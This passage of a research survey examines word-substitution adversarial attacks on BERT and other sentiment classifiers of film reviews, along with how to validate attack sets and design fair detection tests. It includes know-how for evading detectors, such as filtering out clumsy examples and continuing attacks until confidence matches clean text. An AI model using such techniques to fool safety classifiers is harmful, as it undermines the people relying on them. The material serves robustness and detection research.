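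A replacement that splits into several tokens has the same effects as an insertion. If "superfluous" takes three tokens where the original word took one, every later token moves two places, an average over tokens includes two more vectors, and a review that had filled all 510 places loses its last two tokens. The split also raises the number of tokens per word from 1.00 to about 1.05, which a detector can compute from the altered review alone. This signal is noisy because the names of actors and directors often split too, and it partly overlaps with the more general clue that replacements tend to be rare words.

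An attacker can close this leak by accepting only replacements with the same number of tokens as the original word, but this leaves fewer candidates. Replacing tokens instead of words does not solve the problem. If a word is split into two tokens and the attack replaces the second with a token that begins a new word, the token count stays the same but the word count rises by one.

The choice of reviews can also make length a clue to whether a review was attacked. The word-level attack of Liu and colleagues succeeded on 9,627 of the 23,226 reviews that BERT had classified correctly. They allowed up to 102 changes per review whatever its length, so the attack could change every word of a 90-word review but only about a quarter of a 400-word one. If it succeeded more often on short reviews, the successfully attacked reviews would be shorter on average than the full set of clean reviews, even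 though each has the same length as its original. Liu and colleagues avoid this imbalance by using only the originals of the successfully attacked reviews as their clean reviews.

Researchers sometimes select texts by length. Li and colleagues tested CLARE only on texts of at most 100 words, although restaurant reviews, one of their datasets, average 130. That is harmless when measuring an attack, but not when the attacked texts are used to test a detector. If someone attacked only IMDB reviews of up to 100 words and drew the clean ones from the whole dataset, more than half of the clean reviews would be longer than every attacked one. A detector that treated shorter reviews as more suspicious would then rank a random attacked review above a random clean one at least about three times in four, without examining any substitutions.

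### What attackers give up

Natural rewordings often change the number of words. "Don't stand a chance" could become "have no hope", which is one word shorter. In the misfits review, the attack changed "chance" to "opportunities" but left the "a" in front of it, because it could only replace words, not delete them.

In principle, allowing insertions roughly doubles the options for a single edit. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a sixteen-word sentence has about 480,000 versions with one word replaced, 510,000 with one inserted and at most 16 with one removed. Requirements on meaning rule out more replacements than insertions, because a replacement must be close to the original word, while an inserted modifier only has to leave the reviewer's opinion intact. Deletion adds little variety, so the *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), which mixes all three operations, gives removal only the same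 probability as one candidate word to avoid repeatedly proposing the same shortened sentence.

The best-known figures for what attacks lose by keeping sentence length fixed come from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They fine-tuned BERT on texts with a blank token inserted at random, so that it learned to treat the token as an empty space. To insert a word, their attack places a blank in the review and uses gradients to choose a word to fill it. To delete a word, it estimates each word's importance by comparing it with the blank, then removes the most important one. The attack chooses replacement, insertion or deletion at random at each step, and stops when the label flips or the number of steps reaches 30% of the review's length.

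On 1,000 IMDB reviews, this attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 3.5% and changed 1.3% of the tokens. HotFlip, which relies mainly on replacement, reduced accuracy to 8.2% and changed 2.7%. In a review of 262 tokens, these rates amount to about three and seven changes, respectively.

These results do not isolate the effect of length, because Guo and colleagues attacked subword tokens with their own method but whole words with HotFlip, which they re-implemented for BERT. They also did not test their attack with replacement alone. On restaurant reviews, BERT-ATTACK, which only replaces words or parts of words, reduced accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the text. The variable-length attack did almost the same, reducing accuracy to 4.8% by changing 3.7%. The choice of which tokens to delete also matters. When Guo and colleagues deleted tokens at random instead of by importance, their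 attack reduced accuracy on IMDB to 7.9% and changed 5.3% of the tokens, about twice as many as HotFlip.

BAE provides a better comparison because Garg and Ramakrishnan ran it in different modes with the same language model and against the same classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' percentage accuracy on film reviews averaging 20 words.

| Attack mode | LSTM | word-CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
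| No attack | 81.16 | 76.66 | 85.28 |
| Replace only | 24.17 | 20.81 | 44.05 |
| Insert only | 19.11 | 19.49 | 32.05 |
| Replace or insert at each position | 15.08 | 15.56 | 20.34 |
| Replace, then insert beside it | 7.50 | 7.87 | 19.21 |

Keeping the sentence length fixed made the attack much less effective against BERT. Replacement alone flipped BERT's predictions on about 48% of the reviews it had classified correctly, compared with 76% when the attack could either replace or insert words. For about 24% of all test reviews, the flexible attack succeeded and replacement alone did not. The constraint mattered less for the older networks, which were vulnerable to both attacks.

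Even here, the conditions differed slightly between replacement and insertion. BAE requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, but it doesn't check the part of speech of insertions. Insertions also pass the sentence-similarity filter more easily because they leave all the original words in place. In attacks on BERT, the average similarity score was 0.958 for insertion and 0.871 for replacement. Garg and Ramakrishnan also report results for "IMDB", but that set consists of 100 test items averaging under 18 words, so the results don't show how the attacks perform on full-length reviews.

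On full IMDB reviews, Shao and colleagues' insertion attack, AdvExpander, was no stronger than the best substitution attacks. BERT's accuracy fell to 16.4% under AdvExpander, 14.3% under TextFooler and 12.1% under BERT-ATTACK. But the attacks succeeded on different reviews. When a review counted as fooled if either of two attacks worked, accuracy fell to 7.2% with AdvExpander and BERT-ATTACK, compared with 10.5% with the two substitution attacks. An attacker who keeps the length fixed therefore misses some reviews that insertions can flip.

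Defenses designed only for substitutions have the same gap. Shao and colleagues attacked a convolutional network made robust to synonym replacement with Jia and colleagues' method. Insertions reduced its accuracy on IMDB from 79.3% to 6.6%, below the 10.9% of an ordinary word-CNN. On a different task, adding 80,000 TextFooler examples to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy under AdvExpander only from 23.8% to 24.1%.

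### Are fixed-length edits harder to spot?

A review that keeps its original word count plausibly attracts less suspicion. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives an example in which putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a favourable film review flips its label to negative. Any reader would notice the added words because they are nonsense, rather than because they lengthen the review.

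Word replacements can also make readers suspicious. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), readers suspected that a computer had altered 46.55% of the texts from a faster version of the genetic attack and 68.5% of those from the particle swarm attack, both of which only replace words. They suspected the same of 21.43% of the unaltered texts.

Direct comparisons between replacement and insertion disagree. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three people to rate texts from 1 (certainly adversarial) to 5 (certainly original). On two datasets, BAE's replace-only texts averaged 3.91 and 3.89, while those with both replacements and insertions averaged 3.71 and 3.76. This slightly favours a fixed length, but the mixed mode can make two edits at the same place, and the extra editing may explain its lower ratings. TextFooler's texts, which also keep their length, scored lower than both, at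 3.17 and 3.41, so the choice of words made a bigger difference than the insertions.

In Shao and colleagues' study of IMDB reviews, readers rated AdvExpander's longer reviews slightly more natural than TextFooler's, at 2.65 against 2.57 on a three-point scale. The originals scored 2.69. Guo and colleagues' variable-length reviews also scored higher for grammar than HotFlip's, 4.57 against 4.02 out of 5, but the variable-length reviews contained about half as many changes. Results from automatic detectors are no clearer. Liu and colleagues' detectors were less accurate on word substitutions than on reviews translated into another language and back, but back-translation changes much more than the length.

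None of these experiments separates the effect of a fixed length from the effects of the words chosen and the number of edits, so the claim remains untested. A suitable experiment would run the attack in replace-only, insert-only and mixed modes, using the same language model, victim classifier and set of reviews for each. It would keep only reviews for which all three modes can flip the classifier's label, then match the altered versions for number of edits, rarity of the new words and fluency. Human readers and detectors would judge the altered reviews without seeing the originals, with every detector set to flag the same share of clean reviews.

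The detectors would need two tests, one on the altered reviews as they are and one on versions cut to equal token counts. If insertions were easier to detect only in the first test, the detectors would be relying on length, whereas an advantage in both tests would mean they were relying on something else about the inserted words. Distinguishing reliably between detection rates of 80% and 85% would require about 900 reviews per mode if each mode used different reviews, and usually fewer if all modes used the same ones. The short film reviews that Garg and Ramakrishnan used are too few, since BAE's replace-only mode flipped BERT's prediction on only about 440 of them.

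## Checking that the altered review keeps its meaning and reads naturally

A changed label shows a classifier's fragility only if the altered review still expresses the original opinion. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. Someone who read only the altered version might well also call it positive.

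Programs can screen out some failures of this kind cheaply, but each automatic check has gaps that only human readers can fill.

### Automatic checks

The usual check on meaning, a minimum cosine similarity between sentence-encoder vectors, handles antonyms badly. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) tested the Universal Sentence Encoder on "This movie is so good". Replacing "good" with "bad" gave a similarity of 0.90, and replacing it with "tasty" gave 0.89, so no threshold can accept "tasty" and reject "bad". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives TextFooler's threshold as 0.878, which accepts both words, and BAE's as 0.936, which rejects both.

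Herel and colleagues attribute this to how the encoders are trained. Encoders, like the pretrained word vectors in Kim's experiments, learn largely from context, and words with opposite meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Herel and colleagues' own encoder averages vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, and it scores "bad" at 0.63 and "tasty" at 0.95. However, some of those classifiers were trained on sentiment labels, so the encoder is partly a second sentiment classifier and may make the same mistakes as the one under attack.

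A threshold also fails if the program compares the wrong pair of texts. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original. A similarity of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees between the vectors, so two such steps in the same direction could reduce the similarity to the original to 0.54. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews fell from 90% to 49%.

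Researchers often check grammar with LanguageTool, a free rule-based tool. Morris and colleagues found that it reported more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples. The check has to count only new errors, because informal reviews already contain many. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, counted an average of 10.8 errors in unaltered IMDB reviews. LanguageTool also misses errors that readers notice, and a grammatical sentence can still mean the opposite of the original.

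A part-of-speech check lets "bad" replace "good", since both are adjectives. It also allows synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. In examples from Morris and colleagues, "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike" and "great character interaction" became "gargantuan character interaction". A coarse check also ignores inflection, so "can't compare" can become "can't compares".

Hauser and colleagues measured how much context matters for the wrong-sense problem. They had people rate how well substitutions kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. PWWS's substitutions averaged 3.83 when people saw only the two words, but 2.70 when they also saw the surrounding text. TextFooler's average fell less, from 3.88 to 3.47. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and these are often related to the original word in a sense that the sentence does not use.

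The last automatic check uses a language model to measure fluency, usually as perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. A high value means that the text surprised the model. Because the formula averages over n words, one odd word has little effect in a long review. If a replacement is a thousand times less likely than the original word and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 54% in a sixteen-word sentence but by only 4% in a 161-word review. A check on the words around each substitution avoids this dilution.

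An altered review can be fluent without keeping the original's meaning, and taking replacement words from a language model can still introduce errors. BAE gets its replacements from BERT, yet Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues found that 92% of its altered reviews had more grammatical errors than the originals. In one, "one of the dullest movies" became "one of the liest movies", probably because BAE had inserted a fragment of a word.

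### Asking readers about sentiment, meaning and suspicion

Readers should be asked separately what sentiment the altered review expresses, whether its meaning has changed and whether it looks suspicious, because the answers can differ. TextFooler changed the same phrase to "one of the neatest movies". "Neatest" does not mean "dullest", but readers still gave the whole review the most negative score because the rest of the text made the reviewer's opinion clear.

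The wording of the question also affects how people rate the altered text. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler preserves meaning and grammar, and Alzantot and colleagues reported that people found the genetic attack's texts similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two texts "similar" simply because the texts share most of their words. So they highlighted the differences for their own judges and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people judged each example, with 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset. The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below 4, which meant "agree". The judges often disagreed with one another, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer to a question.

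Herel and colleagues had five fluent English speakers rate similarity of meaning for 100 of TextFooler's successful examples from each of four datasets. They accepted examples with an average rating of at least 2.5 out of 4. Their abstract says that "up to 70%" of examples should be discarded, but their results imply 57% for short film reviews, 61% and 73% for two sets of tweets, and 92% for Yelp, so 70% is closer to the average than to the maximum.

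Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues tested whether people could do better than the algorithms. They asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa model on 170 IMDB reviews by replacing single words, without changing the sentiment or making the text unnatural. The screen highlighted influential words and showed the model's prediction after every change. The workers flipped 49% of the labels, compared with 99% for TextFooler, 43% for BAE and 38% for the genetic attack. When other people rated the results, only 58% of the workers' successful reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for the algorithms. Naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the workers' successful reviews and those of any algorithm. The workers needed about 11 queries per successful review, while TextFooler needed 515.

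These percentages may be slightly too favourable, because the analysis left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. Long reviews also make the test easier to pass, since reversing one word leaves most of the evidence unchanged. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people read reviews of at most 50 words, either original or altered by one of nine attacks. They gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. For four attacks, including TextFooler and the faster genetic attack, the figure was between 84% and 88%, not significantly below that for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, it was 55.4%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

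The same readers suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear. The study concludes that grammatical errors do not explain suspicion, but this may be a misreading of its data. The questionnaire asked whether the text followed grammar rules. If "yes" in the published results means that it did, readers suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those they found grammatical.

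Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident the text is unaltered human writing) to 5 (very confident a computer altered it). They used 603 short film reviews, each in its original form and four altered versions. The originals averaged 2.05, the genetic attack 2.23, TextFooler 2.24 and BAE 2.68. The differences between the originals and the first two attacks narrowly missed statistical significance. Three people rated each of 315 texts, and all three agreed on only 43.

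The table brings together the results for TextFooler.

| Study | What readers judged | Texts | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues | Sentiment | IMDB | 93% kept it |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Sentiment | Reviews up to 50 words | 86% correct label (originals 89%) |
| Morris and colleagues | Meaning | IMDB, Yelp, short film reviews | 3.28 out of 5 |
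| Herel and colleagues | Meaning | Short film reviews | 43% acceptable |
| Herel and colleagues | Meaning | Yelp | 8% acceptable |
| Morris and colleagues | Suspicion | Short film reviews | 57% suspected (originals 19%) |
| Tonni and colleagues | Suspicion | Short film reviews | 21% scored 4 or 5 (originals 17%) |

Most of TextFooler's reviews keep their sentiment, but far fewer keep their exact meaning. Tonni and colleagues' suspicion results are hard to reconcile with earlier findings. They suggest counting every score above 1 as suspicion, which raises the suspicion rate for TextFooler's reviews to 65%, close to those findings. But this also raises the rate for the originals to 61%, so it does not explain why readers in the earlier studies could tell the two apart. Their suspicion scores also barely correlated with automatic measures of similarity to the original, so a similarity filter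 cannot replace a test of suspicion.

### TF-adjusted, a stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues used their readers' answers to tighten TextFooler's constraints, left its search unchanged, and called the resulting attack TF-adjusted. After asking people about isolated word pairs, they raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5, the value in the version they tested, to 0.9. They then generated examples with sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where readers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder and does not carry over to the Universal Sentence Encoder. Finally, they used LanguageTool to block any substitution that adds an error.

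| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TF-adjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Readers also found it harder to tell altered short reviews from originals. Their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

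The limit on word similarity lowered the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check. Loose constraints also explain TextFooler's reported advantage over the genetic attack. When both searches ran under TextFooler's constraints on short film reviews, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1%.

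Hauser and colleagues point out that such high thresholds also reject substitutions that readers accept, so the low success rates partly reflect the loss of acceptable examples. TF-adjusted therefore gives a cleaner attack set but underestimates how many reviews an attacker could alter acceptably.

### Do the attacks reveal fragile classifiers?

Hauser and colleagues argue that most synonym attacks succeed by feeding the classifier poor text. They collected ratings of individual substitutions from four attacks on news articles and Yelp reviews. With the surrounding words visible, 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 out of 7, the level of "somewhat agree". The figures were 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE. They then called an altered text valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable, and estimated the share of valid texts as

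P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of acceptable substitutions. With q = 0.24, a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, but a text with three has only a 1.4% chance. Over all the texts, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's examples and 1% of BAE's are valid, and conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack literature suggests. *Elephant in the Room* is less sweeping but points the same way: *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that most attacks fool classifiers with unnatural language that often fails to keep the original label.

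The estimate of 4% assumes that substitutions are independent. Suppose every text has two substitutions, and 48% of substitutions are acceptable in half of the texts but none are in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 11.5% of the texts are valid, twice the 5.8% that the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is too high, because readers probably judge a text more harshly when it contains several changes. The experiment included no ratings of whole texts that could settle the matter.

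A more basic reply is that a sentiment classifier should handle changes that preserve the sentiment, even if they alter the meaning of a word. By that standard, the classifier is wrong about the "neatest" review and, according to the studies of sentiment, about most of TextFooler's other examples. Some examples meet even the stricter standard, such as TF-adjusted's change of "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which flipped BERT's label on a negative review.

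The ratings from Herel and colleagues also suggest that valid attacks are fairly common. After they discount the examples that readers rejected, TextFooler still succeeds on 41.5% of short film reviews, and on 61.4% with their own encoder as the filter. These rates may be too high because their question about "similar meaning" was lenient. But they are several times the 10.6% for TF-adjusted, which suggests that strict thresholds exclude many valid attacks.

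How natural the text must be depends on the attacker's aim. Tonni and colleagues cite an argument by Chen and colleagues that someone evading a filter for offensive language only needs to keep the insult clear. A fake review has to persuade customers, so it also needs to look genuine. Classifiers of film reviews are fragile, but less so than the published attack success rates suggest. The difference is modest for TextFooler if only the sentiment has to be preserved, and much larger for BAE on short texts.

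### What clumsy substitutions do to a detection test

Clumsy examples can make a detector look better than it is. Hauser and colleagues counted how often words occurred in the Yelp training data. The median word TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times, and the median word it inserted occurred 19 times. For PWWS, the counts were 5,715 and 13. A program that only looked for rare words could catch many of these reviews, and a detector that reads hidden states may be responding to the same words. For BERT-ATTACK, the counts were 4,521 and 3,398, so a detector that relied on rarity would lose most of its signal on that attack's reviews.

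If 70% of a hypothetical attack set is clumsy, and a detector catches 95% of the clumsy reviews but 40% of the rest, its overall true positive rate is 78.5%, which hides the lower rate. An attacker who discards the clumsy reviews cuts the overall rate to 40% without knowing anything about the detector. Tonni and colleagues took a step toward such an attack by training a model to predict human suspicion and adding it to TextFooler as a constraint. Readers preferred the constrained version in 18 of 23 pairs.

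A detector that responds to clumsy wording would also flag honest reviews by people with an unusual vocabulary or limited English. Researchers can test for this by inserting synonyms as rare as the attack's into clean reviews and keeping the reviews whose label does not change. If the detector flags these as often as the adversarial reviews, it has learned to recognise odd wording rather than attacks.

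### Accepting an attack set

The procedure below takes its cut-offs from the studies where they offer one. The other numbers are reasonable starting points.

1. **Check the originals.** Ask three people for the sentiment of each original review, and drop it if most of them disagree with the dataset's label.
2. **Confirm the attack.** Run the classifier again on the finished text, check that the label flips and the word count matches, and record every substitution.
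3. **Screen automatically.** Compare each text with the original, never with an intermediate version. Reject new grammatical errors, changed parts of speech and antonyms listed in a dictionary. If people will rate every remaining text, set the similarity and fluency limits loosely. Otherwise, use TF-adjusted's thresholds with the encoder for which they were chosen.
4. **Ask about sentiment.** Show five people the altered review alone, with "positive", "negative" and "unclear" as answers. Accept it if at least four choose the original label.
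5. **Ask about meaning.** Show different people both versions with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Texts that average at least 4 out of 5 form the strict set. Texts that pass only the sentiment test form a separate, looser set.
6. **Ask about suspicion.** Show a third group a shuffled mix of originals and altered reviews, with no two versions of the same review. Individual ratings are too inconsistent to reject single texts, so compare the share of suspected texts in each set with the share among the originals.
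7. **Sample if the set is too large.** Rating 400 random texts measures a pass rate of 90% to within about three percentage points. This shows how many bad texts the set contains but does not remove them.
8. **Report the losses.** Give the number of reviews attacked, flipped and accepted, and run the detector separately on the strict, looser and rejected sets. If it does well only on the rejected set, it is probably detecting clumsiness.

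## Setting up a fair detection test

To test a detector, researchers give it a mix of clean and adversarial reviews and count how many of each it flags. The result depends on which clean reviews they use, whether they keep the attacks that failed, and how they turn the counts into a score.

### Choosing the clean reviews

Yoo and colleagues describe two test designs. In the separate-sample design, researchers draw two non-overlapping samples of test reviews. They attack the correctly classified reviews in one sample and keep the successful results as the adversarial set. The other sample, unaltered, is the clean set. In the same-sample design, they draw only one sample. The successful attacks on it form the adversarial set and all its original reviews form the clean set, so the clean set includes the original of every adversarial review.

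Drawing the clean and adversarial reviews from the same sample keeps the two sets similar in subject, style and length, but the attack's success rate then determines the ratio between them. TextFooler flipped 99% of BERT's correct predictions on IMDB, which gives almost as many adversarial reviews as clean ones. Its stricter version, TF-adjusted, flipped only 11%, which gives about nine clean reviews for every adversarial one. With separate samples, researchers can choose the ratio. Mozes and colleagues use one sample but balance the sets by randomly drawing as many clean reviews as there are adversarial ones. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the scores.

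Using separate samples or the same sample made little difference to detection rates in Yoo and colleagues' experiments. One detector caught 84.6% of IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler with separate samples and 82.6% with the same sample. Which reviews are drawn can matter more. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) used separate samples and repeated each test with ten random draws. For two of their nine attacks on IMDB, the share of clean reviews wrongly flagged varied by more than 30 percentage points between draws. A result from a single draw may therefore be a poor measure of the detector's performance.

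### Including failed attacks

Attackers don't always know which of their reviews will fool the classifier, so a real collection would also contain failed attempts. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, call a test easy if its adversarial set contains only successful attacks, and hard if it also contains failed ones. This is a separate question from where the clean reviews come from, but both papers number their options 1 and 2:

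| Label | Meaning in Yoo and colleagues | Meaning in Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | Separate samples | Successful attacks only |
| Scenario 2 | Same sample | Failed attacks included |

Both of Yoo and colleagues' main designs leave out failed attacks, so their Scenario 2 is still easy in Gao and colleagues' sense.

Including failed attacks in a test can lower a detector's scores considerably. Yoo and colleagues found that scores fell drastically for BAE and TF-adjusted but changed little for TextFooler and PWWS, which almost never failed. In Gao and colleagues' tests, scores fell even for TextFooler, which suggests that it failed more often in their experiments.

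Some failed attempts are nearly identical to the original review, so a low detection rate across all attempts doesn't show that an attack is subtle. But an operator who surveys customer opinion would want to discard failed attempts too. Reporting separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks shows how hard the successful ones are to detect and how many of the failed ones the operator could discard.

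### The scores

Let TP be the number of adversarial reviews that the detector flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of clean reviews that it flags and TN the number it passes. Then

TPR = TP / (TP + FN),

FPR = FP / (FP + TN),

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial reviews that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean reviews that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are adversarial. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it is low if either is low.

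Yoo and colleagues describe TPR as the fraction of predicted adversarial samples that are truly adversarial, which is precision. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeats the mistake. The published numbers show that only the wording is wrong. In one test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial reviews and an FPR of 10%, Yoo and colleagues report a "TPR" of 48.7% and an F1 of 61.4%. These figures are consistent if the detector caught 48.7% of the attacks. If 48.7% were its precision, it would have caught only 9.5% of them, and F1 would be 16%.

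F1 depends on the mixture of reviews as well as on the detector. With r clean reviews for every adversarial one,

F1 = 2TPR / (1 + TPR + r × FPR).

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has an F1 of 90% in a balanced test, but only 15% if there are 99 clean reviews for each adversarial one. Yoo and colleagues' results show the same effect. On IMDB reviews attacked with TF-adjusted, their detector caught 98.8% of the attacks with both separate samples and the same sample, but its F1 was 95.0% with separate samples and 73.7% with the same sample. Even a detector that flags every review, and so can't tell adversarial reviews from clean ones, gets an F1 of 67% in a balanced test.

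Most detectors give each review a suspicion score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The AUC measures how well these scores separate adversarial reviews from clean ones without fixing a threshold. Suppose three adversarial reviews score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If each adversarial review is paired with each clean one, the adversarial review has the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Ties count as half, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

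The AUC doesn't change with the ratio of clean to adversarial reviews, but it includes thresholds at which the detector would flag far too many clean reviews. For the related problem of detecting machine-written text, *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. A partial AUC, which covers only low FPRs, avoids some of this problem. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports one limited to FPRs of at most 1%.

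### When attacks are rare

In a balanced test, half of the reviews are adversarial. Attacks on a real service are probably much rarer, and this changes what a flag means. If π is the share of reviews that are adversarial,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews are adversarial. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 90 of the adversarial reviews and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 8% of its 1,080 flags are correct. An operator who discards every flagged review loses 11 clean reviews for each adversarial one removed. If the FPR is 1% and the TPR is still 90%, the detector flags 99 clean reviews, and about 48% of its flags are correct. The FPR would have to be about 0.1% for 90% of the flags to be correct.

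Yoo and colleagues fixed the false positive rate (FPR) at 10% in all their experiments, though they suggested that the standard should become stricter as detectors improve. A stricter threshold misses more attacks. Mozes and colleagues tested their own detector at FPRs of 1% and 5%. It caught 33.6% to 90.0% of adversarial reviews on IMDB and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the threshold.

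Researchers should set the threshold on clean reviews that they don't use in the final test. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), which also concerns machine-written text, describes setting the threshold for an FPR of 1% on one half of the clean documents and checking on the other half whether it gives that rate. The calibration uses no attacked text. The check needs many documents, and SST-2's test set is small. Ten false alarms among 1,000 clean reviews, for example, are consistent with a true FPR between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

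The overall FPR can also be acceptable even when the rate for one kind of text is high. In the same experiments, the RADAR detector flagged 61% of 50-word human-written texts. A test on film reviews should therefore report the FPR separately for short and long reviews, and for positive and negative ones.

### Three ways a test can mislead

If researchers attack reviews before dividing them into training and test data, the original of a review may end up in one set and its altered version in the other. A detector that has memorised the original as clean during training may label the altered version clean too, which makes the detector look worse than it is. Memorising a review makes the detector look better than it is when the training data contain TextFooler's version and the test data contain PWWS's. Researchers can prevent both errors by dividing the original reviews first and keeping all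 versions of each one in the same set.

A similar problem can arise when a detector is tested on texts from the classifier's own training data. Classifiers are usually more accurate and more confident on these texts, so the results may not hold for new reviews. Gao and colleagues made their adversarial examples from 1,500 training texts per dataset.

Misclassified clean reviews can also distort a result. The classifier gets every successful adversarial review wrong, so a detector may learn to recognise the classifier's errors instead of attacks. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, BERT classified 91.9% of IMDB reviews correctly. A hypothetical detector that flagged every misclassified review would catch all successful attacks and wrongly flag 8.1% of clean reviews. It would pass a test with a 10% limit on false alarms without detecting word substitution at all.

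This program would score perfectly if researchers removed misclassified reviews from the clean set. Both of Yoo and colleagues' designs keep them in, but this reveals the problem only if the limit on the FPR is below the classifier's error rate. Reporting the FPR separately for correctly classified and misclassified clean reviews would reveal the problem at any limit.

The third problem comes from the point at which attacks stop. Most attacks end as soon as the label flips, so the classifier often gives the wrong label a probability only slightly above 50%. It is usually much more confident about ordinary reviews. A simple detector can exploit this by using the score

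s(x) = 1 − max P(class | x),

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to a class. An adversarial review with 56% confidence in its label gets a score of 0.44, while an ordinary review with 98% confidence gets 0.02. Any more elaborate detector should beat this confidence baseline, or its extra machinery may add nothing.

Yin and colleagues found that more elaborate detectors relied on the same clue. The attacks that Yoo and colleagues' detector caught had smaller gaps between the probabilities of the two most likely classes than the attacks it missed. So Yin and colleagues continued the search after the label flipped, until the wrong label had a probability of at least 0.9 on SST-2. They chose this value to make the average confidence about the same as for unaltered text, so that the confidence baseline would have little difference to detect. With the longer search, readers' average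 rating of how well the altered texts kept the original meaning fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

The confidence baseline and Yoo and colleagues' detector both did much worse on these texts, though the detector still did better than chance. Its F1 was between 30.8% and 47.9% in four tests. Yin and colleagues call this worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%, but flagging reviews at random with an FPR of 10%, the limit in their main experiments, gives an F1 of only 17% in a balanced test. The detector's AUC in the same four tests was between 72.6% and 85.2%, also well above chance.

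### Perplexity and word frequency

Two other baselines look for unusual wording. A perplexity detector computes each review's perplexity with a language model such as GPT-2 and flags high values. It needs neither attack examples nor access to the classifier. But unaltered reviews also differ widely in perplexity, because some people write in fragments or mention obscure names. When Colombo and colleagues tested GPT-2 perplexity on attacks against BERT, catching 90% of the attacks meant flagging 58.4% of the clean texts, averaged over three datasets.

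Frequency-guided word substitutions, or FGWS, is the detector that Mozes and colleagues built on their observation that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the average natural logarithm of a word's frequency in the training data fell from 6.9 for the original words to 4.4 for their replacements. The typical original word was therefore about 12 times as common as its replacement. FGWS tries to undo such changes and watches how the classifier reacts:

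1. Look up how often each word of the review occurs in the classifier's training data.
2. Select the words whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
3. For each selected word, collect its synonyms from WordNet and its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors.
4. Replace the word with the most common of these candidates, provided that the candidate is more common than the word itself.
5. Run the classifier on the review before and after these replacements, and flag the review if confidence in the original label falls by more than a second threshold, γ.

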